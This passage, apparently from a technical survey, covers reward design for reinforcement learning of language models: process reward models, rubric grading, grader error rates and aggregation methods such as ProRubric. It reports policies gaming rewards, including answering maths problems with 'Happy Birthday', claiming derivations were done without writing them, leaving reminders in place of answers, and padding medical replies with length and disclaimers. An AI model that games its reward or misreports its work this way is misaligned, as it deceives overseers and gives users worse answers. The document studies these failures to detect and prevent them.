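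### Training on step scores

The process reward model in these experiments did well on the usual tests. It scored slightly higher than the best published result on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. When it used the soft minimum to pick from 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 42.4% for a single answer and 57.4% for a majority vote.

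Cheng and colleagues then used RLOO to train three Qwen policies on about 8,000 problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when they mixed in some verified answers. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the soft minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. It also needed only about 30% as many steps as training on verified answers alone to reach a given accuracy on MATH500.

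| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Verified final answers | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores, soft minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, with verified answers for a tenth of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The 49.3% is probably an error, because the five scores listed for that policy average 48.3%. The 53.3% also depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23, where the mixed reward scored 82.5% and the other two rewards scored 60.0%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the three rewards gave that policy nearly the same average. The mixed reward's advantage is more convincing for the other two policies, where it leads by about 2.5 to 3.5 points without AMC23.

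These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later. Without verified answers, the step-score reward kept rising after step 270 while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. The soft minimum doesn't prevent this. Adding a step can never raise the lowest score, so a policy that can't solve a problem gets the most reward by writing very little.

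This failure appeared in every run that used only step scores, and verified answers for about 800 problems prevented it. Best-of-1,024 selection had not revealed the failure, presumably because an ordinary policy almost never answers a mathematics problem with birthday wishes.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already reported that policies trained on step scores produced nonsensical text and unnecessary steps. Cheng and colleagues suggest using a process reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested such a model. The policy trained with it averaged 41.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38% for a policy trained on verified answers and 34.0% for one trained with a version of the model that scored steps without written reasoning.

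### Answers that claim to contain a derivation

Many science questions ask for an explanation or derivation that a program can't check. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies on such questions, using rubrics with weighted criteria. Qwen3-32B graded each criterion yes or no without giving reasons, and GRPO compared eight answers per prompt.

They prepared the policies for this training in two ways. Some policies were trained to imitate answers from a larger model that was given the rubric and told to maximize the score. Others wrote their own answers and were trained on the probability that the larger model, also given the rubric, assigned to each next word.

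After reinforcement learning, the policy that had started by imitating answers often claimed success instead of doing the work. One prompt asked for a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a constraint on how close particles can be. The policy wrote that the distribution had been derived, that the argument was factual and that the response met the rubric criteria. This answer received full marks, while the other policy wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

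At step 600, a keyword search flagged claims like these in 3,082 of 4,096 answers from the first policy (75.2%) and in 1.7% of answers from the second. Wang and colleagues had the same grader rescore the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. They then removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer.

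| Grading of the same 4,096 answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.8297 |
| New instructions for flagged answers | 0.4224 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.4040 |

Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions, and the flagged answers lost 0.57 on average. Because the answers, criteria and weights stayed the same, only changes in the grader's verdicts could have changed the weighted sum, so the fault was in the grader.

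Changing the weights could not have fixed it, because an answer that passes every criterion earns full marks under any set of positive weights. At step 600, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of prompt groups. Every rubric reward in such a group equals the group's mean, so the policy learns nothing from it. Even if one of the eight answers contained a real derivation, the rubric reward would not favor it over seven empty claims. Only other reward terms, such as a length penalty, could separate them.

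Such ties are harmless when all eight answers really are good. Developers can use stored scores to track the share of tied groups, and read a few of the answers when that share rises.

The regrading shows less about the second policy, whose score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Only 1.7% of its answers were flagged and the rest kept their original scores, so the average could barely have moved. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini checked every answer to a fixed set of questions for unsupported claims. The two preparations scored 0.815 and 0.829 with a 7-billion-parameter policy, so the gap at step 600 may not be typical.

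In another run, Wang and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize the score from the larger model's prompt. The policy then learned to write outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote reminders to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, and received 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a search for such reminders flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

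Requiring quotations exposes missing derivations but may not expose wrong ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its grader gave too much credit to proofs whose sections and lemmas mirrored the rubric, even when the central claim was false. Answer C in the divisor problem would also pass a quotation check, because it names the right theorem and shows its working. Developers also need to know how often the grader makes such mistakes as training continues, which the next section examines.

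### Tying rubric criteria to individual steps

A rubric score normally applies to the whole answer, so training reinforces its good and bad steps alike. To measure how often this gives a step the wrong signal, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 1,000 mathematics solutions from a Qwen3 policy and had a language model judge each step. It judged 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with the right final answer, and 49.9% of the steps correct in solutions with a wrong final answer.

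Their method, SRaR, asks the grader to name the step that each criterion applies to. Meeting a criterion for a standard step or a useful insight adds credit to that step, while making a listed mistake subtracts it. The method then normalizes the credit for each step number across the group, as GRPO does with whole-answer rewards. The total signal for each word is

(advantage from the final answer) + (normalized rubric credit for its step)

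As in ordinary GRPO, a criterion that every answer meets at the same step adds nothing. Reweighting matters only when more than one criterion varies at the same step.

With the same rubrics and grader, an 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks under SRaR, compared with 69.0% when each rubric score applied to the whole answer. For a 32-billion-parameter policy, the averages were 75.8% and 73.1%. The 8-billion-parameter policy still averaged 71.0% with a much smaller grader, so the method doesn't seem to need a particularly strong one. In a check of 664 verdicts, the usual grader agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time on whether an answer met a criterion. When both assigned the criterion to a particular step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time.

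Whole-answer rubric scores also encouraged visible effort. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the average number of self-correction phrases per answer rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4 with whole-answer scores and 14.8 with SRaR. Xie and colleagues report that 48.1% of answers got stuck in loops with whole-answer scores and 26.5% with SRaR. But the rate was 56.8% before training, so the whole-answer reward can't have originally caused the looping.

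A policy can also raise its reward by changing how it divides an answer into steps. When Xie and colleagues removed the normalization, average accuracy fell to 56.8%, and the policy put its entire solution into a single step. Without normalization, criteria that all answers met earned credit, and one long step could collect all of that credit. One of Cheng and colleagues' runs failed similarly. Its formula penalized answers with more steps, so the policy stopped separating steps with blank lines.

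SRaR always included a check of the final answer, so these results don't show whether naming a step would stop a policy from claiming derivations it hasn't written. Evidence that SRaR improves the reasoning itself is also limited. On AIME 2025, 14 of 30 solutions under SRaR had a right answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29 under whole-answer scores.

### What a right final answer shows about the reasoning

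Someone can simplify 16/64 to the correct answer, 1/4, by the invalid method of crossing out the two sixes. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example for one of six kinds of faulty solution that still reach the right answer. Others include proving a general rule from a few cases and dividing by a quantity that might be zero. In a "Miracle Step", the correct result appears after working that doesn't lead to it.

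Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are common. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the right-answer solutions from several language models. In Xie and colleagues' sample, half of the right-answer solutions contained at least one step that the judge considered wrong. Stronger models make these mistakes too. On 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 solutions had the same kind of problem, as did 12 of 25 from o4-mini.

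A reward based on final answers gives these solutions full credit. *FAPO* suggests that this helps at first, because a policy that can't yet reason well still learns from flawed successes, but later reinforces unreliable habits. Mang and colleagues compared this reward with one that grades the whole solution against a rubric for each problem. They gave each policy 1,024 attempts at problems from AIME 2024 and counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and sound reasoning. The policy trained on final answers solved 26.7%, and the one trained on rubrics solved 62.6%. If only the answer has to be right, the figures work out to 57.9% and 83.9%. Checking only final answers still ranked the two policies correctly, but it more than doubled the solve rate of the one trained on final answers.

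A wrong final answer is stronger evidence, because if the problem has a definite result and the checker works, at least one step must be wrong or missing. Developers can also use this to test a step grader. In Xie and colleagues' sample, the judge approved every step in 18 solutions with wrong final answers, so it probably missed a mistake in most of them.

The answer checker needs testing too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) examined 500 answers to MATH500 problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones, for reasons such as giving a decimal instead of a fraction. A language model used as a checker rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) suggests rewriting known correct answers in equivalent forms to see which ones a checker rejects, then changing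 their meaning to see which wrong answers it accepts.

Even a correct checker can reward text that nobody wants. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores while keeping verified answers for some problems. Around step 361, long and repetitive solutions began to reach right answers, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving repetitive solutions no reward didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

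Final answers are a good way to detect that a reweighting meant to improve reasoning has failed, but a poor way to confirm that it has worked, because two weightings might select equally many right answers while one selects far more sound derivations. To check for this, the developer can take problems where both weightings lead to the right answer and have people compare the derivations without knowing which weighting selected each.

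A check that takes less work is to change the numbers in a problem and ask again. For example, crossing out the twos in 12/24 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2, which exposes the faulty method. Changing the numbers also helps when the policy has memorized an answer. Mang and colleagues asked a model for answers without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely replies. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model's solutions had contained Miracle Steps, and for 63% of the problems with other kinds of faulty solution.

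## Rubric training in medicine and science with a weak and a strong grader

A program can't check the answer to a question such as whether allergies can cause a cough, so training on such questions depends on a grader that scores answers against a rubric. The grader may credit answers that don't meet the criteria. The rubric may also leave out something important, so an answer can meet the criteria and still be poor. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured these two failures separately.

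### One policy, two graders and three judges

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with automatically generated rubrics. Its medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria each. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were the same.

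Every 25 training steps, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. This panel was not used in training. It used the same rubrics and weights as the training grader, so any gap between their rewards must come from different verdicts on the same criteria.

To look for faults in the rubrics, the researchers had the same three models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it. Neither comparison uses the training grader, so its mistakes can't explain a difference between their results.

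### The exploitation rate

A grader makes mistakes before training starts. To see what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues compare each checkpoint with the one before it. A criterion counts as newly credited if the grader accepts it now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is then

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

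In this invented example, a policy answers a question about a painkiller:

| Criterion | Weight | Grader, previous checkpoint | Grader, this checkpoint | Judges who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose | 5 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Names three warning signs | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why to avoid alcohol | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Describes the cause of the pain | 4 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |

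The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10. The dose criterion, with a weight of 5, is the only one of these that all three judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. If two rejections were enough, it would be 70%. The last row is also a mistake, but it doesn't count because its criterion was already credited earlier. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the measure conservative. It still includes some noise, because a policy's answers vary between checkpoints even when training has taught it nothing new.

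### Results under each grader

The table shows the exploitation rates alongside the results of an earlier test, which compared each grader's verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority vote.

| Grader and domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Undeserved credits, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
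| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score went from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the reward and the panel's score rose together. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher panel scores when trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

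The two medical runs ranked the same way on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The policy trained with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, still above its starting score. It lost about 19% of its gain according to the published scores, although the paper's text gives 25%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

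Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs. But *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper partly from the same company, reports a similar pattern from training Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

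### How the graders went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that lists two symptoms when the criterion requires three. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim.

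GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the wrong credits split in nearly the same proportions for both models, and those proportions barely changed during training. The grading instructions for both models already required every part of a criterion to be met, so stricter wording may not help much. Before increasing the weight on a criterion with several parts, a developer could split it and have the grader check each part separately.

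### What agreement predicted

In both domains, the better grader agreed more with the panel before training. The share of undeserved credits is more informative than agreement, because a policy can exploit those mistakes. Before training, the panel gave credit for about 25% of the rubric weight in medicine and 30% in science. If similar shares hold in the agreement test, about 37% of GPT-4o-mini's credits in medicine and 43% in science were undeserved, compared with 18% and 17% for GPT-OSS-120B. A grader can therefore agree with the panel on 83% of verdicts even though more than a third of its credits are undeserved.

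This is a favorable case for agreement, because the researchers chose two graders of very different quality. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports another success for agreement. It compares a small grader that reads its verdicts from a language model's internal representation with a larger one that writes them out. The small grader matched GPT-4o's verdicts better (a score of 0.835 against 0.609) and trained a better science policy (a rubric score of 0.643 against 0.594).

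In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a fine-tuned answer checker for mathematics did well on fixed answers, but after about 450 training steps its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts, and training eventually collapsed. Training did not collapse with the same checker when it had not been fine-tuned.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington et al., 2026) even found a case where GPT-OSS-120B appeared to be a worse grader than GPT-4o-mini. Each grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. On a HealthBench subset with a limit of about 4,000 characters per answer, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.208 and the one trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.296, compared with 0.266 before training. But 97% of the GPT-OSS-120B policy's answers hit the limit, and GPT-4o-mini also judged the results. With a much higher limit, the policies trained with each of the study's five graders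 beat the untrained model, so the cutoff probably explains much of the loss.

Human experts' verdicts supported ranking GPT-OSS-120B above GPT-4o-mini but didn't clearly place it below the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues compared models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain, using macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, and the panel members ranged from 79.4 to 81.3. Some of the credits that GPT-OSS-120B gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. The experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models against different rubrics, so the check doesn't directly validate the panel's verdicts on the trained policies.

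A developer can't use agreement on individual criteria to compare two weightings, because reweighting doesn't change the grader's verdicts and the agreement is therefore the same for both. Agreement can still show which criteria the grader judges reliably enough to carry more weight.

### What the strong grader did not prevent

The medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B looked much better when the judges used the rubric. They preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of 500 prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost:

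| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three judges gave lower overall ratings after training. With the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the overall rating fell less than half as far as with GPT-4o-mini in medicine and about a fifth as far in science. But even in science, the policy trained with the strong grader won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

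However, the instructions and rating scale for the judges without a rubric favored short answers. They were told to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counted errors, with the lowest rating for five or more, so an answer twice as long with the same share of false claims would tend to score lower. This is a reasonable standard, because readers would meet more false claims in the longer answer. The check against human experts covered only verdicts on criteria, not which of two answers was better overall.

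*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with the same starting policy, rubrics and judging instructions but a different training grader. The trained policy beat the untrained model on only 3.1% of medical prompts and 38.6% of science prompts. Its medical answers grew from about 2,400 to 9,200 characters, and some ended with a sign-off and then started again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also reports that a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

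The reversal doesn't happen in every setting. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a system that retrieves documents and answers from them. Two judges without the rubric each scored every rubric-trained version above the versions trained only on retrieval. The judges had a reference answer to compare against, and their instructions mentioned correctness, completeness and relevance but not brevity.

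### Rewards for including things

The reversal probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. They included specific facts, lists of symptoms, advice to see a doctor, and stylistic features. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to avoid errors or other faults, carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither group.

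After training with GPT-OSS-120B, the medical policy met 42.5% of the presence-based criteria by weight, up from 27.6%. The share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can add those to almost any medical answer without any gain in medical knowledge.

An obvious response is to give the absence-based criteria more weight. We can estimate the effect on the existing answers from these figures. If the absence-based criteria carried a share a of the weight and the presence-based ones carried the rest, the trained policy's advantage in percentage points would be

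14.9(1 − a) − 2.0a

With equal weights, the trained policy would still lead by about 6.5 points. The rubric would favor the untrained model only if the absence-based criteria had more than 88% of the weight. Scores on those criteria fell only slightly, even though the judges without a rubric saw large losses in correctness, relevance and conciseness. Training under different weights would produce different answers, so this calculation can't predict the outcome of a new run, but it does suggest that the rubrics lacked criteria for much of what went wrong.

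Longer answers link the presence-based criteria to the loss of quality. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose with the total number of claims. To avoid confusing hard prompts with the effect of training, the researchers compared each prompt's results with that prompt's own average across checkpoints. When a policy met more presence-based criteria on a prompt, its answer also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The correlation with the share of claims that were false was close to zero, so the extra errors seem to come from answers making more claims.

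The pattern was milder on HealthBench, whose rubrics give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight. Judges without a rubric rated the trained policy only 0.24 lower overall on its prompts. But answers to these prompts also lengthened less, and the policy had trained on the other rubrics, so the smaller drop doesn't show that a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

These correlations don't establish the cause, since many things change together during training, and Mahmoud and colleagues left a direct test of reweighting as a next step. Ryu and colleagues provide some evidence by changing the reward to the harmonic mean of the rubric score and the share of sentences that were both necessary and factually correct. This mean stays low if either part is low. The policy trained on this reward beat the untrained model on 68.0% of medical prompts, compared with 3.1% under the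 ordinary rubric reward and 8.5% when they only raised the weights on absence-based criteria. It still covered nearly as much of the rubric, 32.5% against 35.7%. The judges' instructions also favored short, accurate answers, so some of this improvement was expected.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Grading every checkpoint with three large models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric. They add the rubric's criteria to the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

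gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

For example, if the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. Each token is typically about 1.5 times as probable with the rubric, since exp(0.4) ≈ 1.5. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to produce text without the rubric that is more like the text it would produce with it.

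Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two measures that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the turning points are better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked, meaning it came closest to zero, within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, both peaked in the middle of training, while the training reward was highest at or near the end. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score.

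The signal would mislead if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, because the gap could then narrow without any improvement. The panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the medical run with GPT-4o-mini. The untrained policy already scored 0.75 with the rubric, about twice the trained policy's best score without it.

The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures progress towards the answers the rubric encourages. If those answers are long lists of loosely relevant facts, the gap narrows as the policy learns to write them. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, it kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The added instructions also list the criteria without their weights, so reweighting the criteria doesn't change the target answers for a given policy. A developer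 can use the gap to decide when to stop a run, but needs a judgment made without the rubric to tell whether the new weights have produced better answers.

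## Clinical rubrics where new weights failed and a new aggregation helped

Mahmoud and colleagues left a direct test of reweighting to later work, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports one. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions with an ordinary weighted sum of the criteria. They then repeated the training with new weights and again with other ways of combining the same criteria.

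### Coverage rose and appropriateness fell

Each run used GRPO with eight answers per prompt for 300 steps, with no KL penalty unless stated otherwise. Doubao-mini graded the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the trained policies against two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on conversation-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria that the researchers kept out of training. They cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example whether it clearly states an emergency referral.

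Averaged over three runs, training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that message, one of which requires that excess text not distract the user from seeking care. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

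DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an imperfect substitute for physicians. On HealthBench's test of judges, it scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians' labels, close to the average physician's 0.65. On complex answers it scored 0.45, clearly below the average physician's 0.57.

### What the new weights were

The reweighted run, called "Weighted", kept the wording of every criterion and still added up separate verdicts. Only the weights changed:

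| Type of criterion | Share of criteria | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 13.5% | Three times the original |
| Duplicate | 11.3% | 0 |
| Formatting | 7.2% | 0 |
| Needless test | 2.6% | −1 |
| All others | About 65% | Unchanged |

This is close to what a sensible developer would try first, but it had no measurable benefit. Appropriateness ended at 25.3 and coverage at 32.0, both within normal run-to-run variation of the results with the original weights. Answers became slightly longer, at 12,400 characters.

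The result is evidence against a moderate shift of emphasis among these criteria, but weaker evidence about larger shifts. If the original weights were equal and the types did not overlap, the critical criteria went from 13.5% of the positive weight to about 38%, so most of the reward still came from the other criteria. Giving the critical criteria 80% would have required a multiplier of about 19.

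A larger multiplier might also have less effect than its size suggests, because of the unequal gains described in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. Suppose a grader credits 95% of answers that contain a clear referral but also 80% of those that don't. The gap is 0.15, so tripling a weight of 1 raises the criterion's influence from 0.15 to 0.45. A reminder to drink fluids, which the grader detects reliably, could have an influence of 0.9 with its weight unchanged.

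Some graders give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 medical answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and deleted everything that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When they deleted only generic statements, the two graders kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Loosely worded criteria can cause the same problem. In their example, the answer should ask for the patient's location, but the criterion only requires that it "considers the patient's location", so a passing remark about regional differences earns credit.

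Another run shows that a weighted sum can do better with different criteria. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It made up between a sixth and a third of the new total weight. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, and coverage did not fall. The researchers do not count the criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the held-out physician criteria. The training grader also applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the grader's rejections of the untrained model's answers and found 52% of them unwarranted. The criterion seems to have helped mainly by discouraging extra material.

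### Compensation between criteria

The researchers attribute the failure to summing the criteria, which lets points earned on one make up for points lost on another. One training rubric, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and stating that the pain followed a car accident earns 8. The second takes no medical judgment and earns its points even if the rest of the answer is poor. A policy that often misses the urgent decision can therefore raise its score more reliably by collecting easy points.

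A conjunctive aggregation gives credit only when several criteria hold together. The researchers sort the criteria into K groups, which they call dimensions. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i (or avoids the fault, if the criterion is negative) and 0 otherwise. For a group Iₖ, the score, weight and total reward are

sₖ = Π qᵢ over i in Iₖ,  Wₖ = Σ |wᵢ| over i in Iₖ,  R = Σ Wₖsₖ / Σ Wₖ

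If the policy complies with each criterion independently with probability pᵢ, the expected reward changes with pᵢ at the rate

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / Σ Wₗ) · Π pⱼ, over the other criteria j in the same group.

In a plain sum, this rate is the criterion's share of the weight, but under the conjunction it depends on how likely it is that all the other criteria in the group hold.

An invented rubric for chest pain has three equally weighted criteria in one group. The table shows how many points (out of 100) the expected reward gains if the policy meets a criterion 10 percentage points more often.

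| Criterion | How often the policy meets it | Sum, equal weights | All three must hold | Sum, weights 0.64, 0.14, 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 20% | 3.3 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Lists warning signs | 90% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Advises rest while waiting | 60% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The 5.4 is 10 × 0.9 × 0.6. The conjunction makes the missing decision worth 4.5 times as much as the warning signs the policy already lists.

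The last column shows that a weighted sum can temporarily create the same relative incentives. But once the policy calls for an ambulance 90% of the time, the conjunctive gains become 5.4, 5.4 and 8.1, which favors the advice to rest, while the fixed weights still favor the ambulance. The right weights also differ from question to question, because they depend on which criteria are hard for the policy to meet, so tripling every critical weight can't account for the differences.

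However, under the conjunction, an answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance earns no credit, the same as one that contains only the two easier items. The weights in the last column would correctly score the first higher, at 0.64 to 0.36. In large groups of criteria, full compliance can also become too rare to learn from. A policy that meets each of eight criteria 70% of the time, independently, meets all eight only 6% of the time, and 62% of batches of eight answers would contain no answer that earns credit.

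### How ProRubric groups the criteria

The researchers' method, ProRubric, uses a language model to divide each rubric into two to five dimensions before training. The model rewrites each dimension as a paragraph and adds a failure clause, which states a condition that cancels credit for that dimension whatever else the answer contains. The car-accident rubric became four dimensions: emergency recognition (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer gets no credit for emergency recognition if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

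High scores on some dimensions can still make up for low scores on others, because the reward adds the dimension scores together. An answer that fails emergency recognition can earn the other 174 of the 233 points, or 75% of the reward.

### Which changes helped

The main results for the 4-billion-parameter policy are averages over three runs:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
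|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria, grouped verbatim | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
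| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Strict conjunction does not seem essential, since one holistic score from 1 to 10 and partial credit within each dimension did about as well as ProRubric. None of these versions rewards any criterion separately. The single-dimension version gave the weakest learning signal, with identical rewards in about two-thirds of its batches.

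GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, also scored every new aggregation above the weighted sum, but it scored verbatim grouping (22.4) slightly higher than the holistic score (21.6) and ProRubric (20.3). The evidence for replacing the weighted sum is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

The grouped runs also changed the grader's task, because the grader returned one verdict on a whole group of criteria instead of separate verdicts for a program to multiply. A developer who multiplies stored verdicts could get worse results, because each mistaken rejection fails the whole group. If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of met criteria, an answer that meets all eight criteria in a group passes only 43% of the time.

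Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found signs of this problem. They marked which criteria depend on others, such as credit for using evidence, which should count only if the facts are right. When a failed prerequisite removed all credit for the criteria that depend on it, a Qwen2.5 policy scored 54.6 on HealthBench, below the 56.7 from a plain sum. A softer rule scored 62.9. It multiplies the dependent criterion's score by

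q + (1 − q)λ

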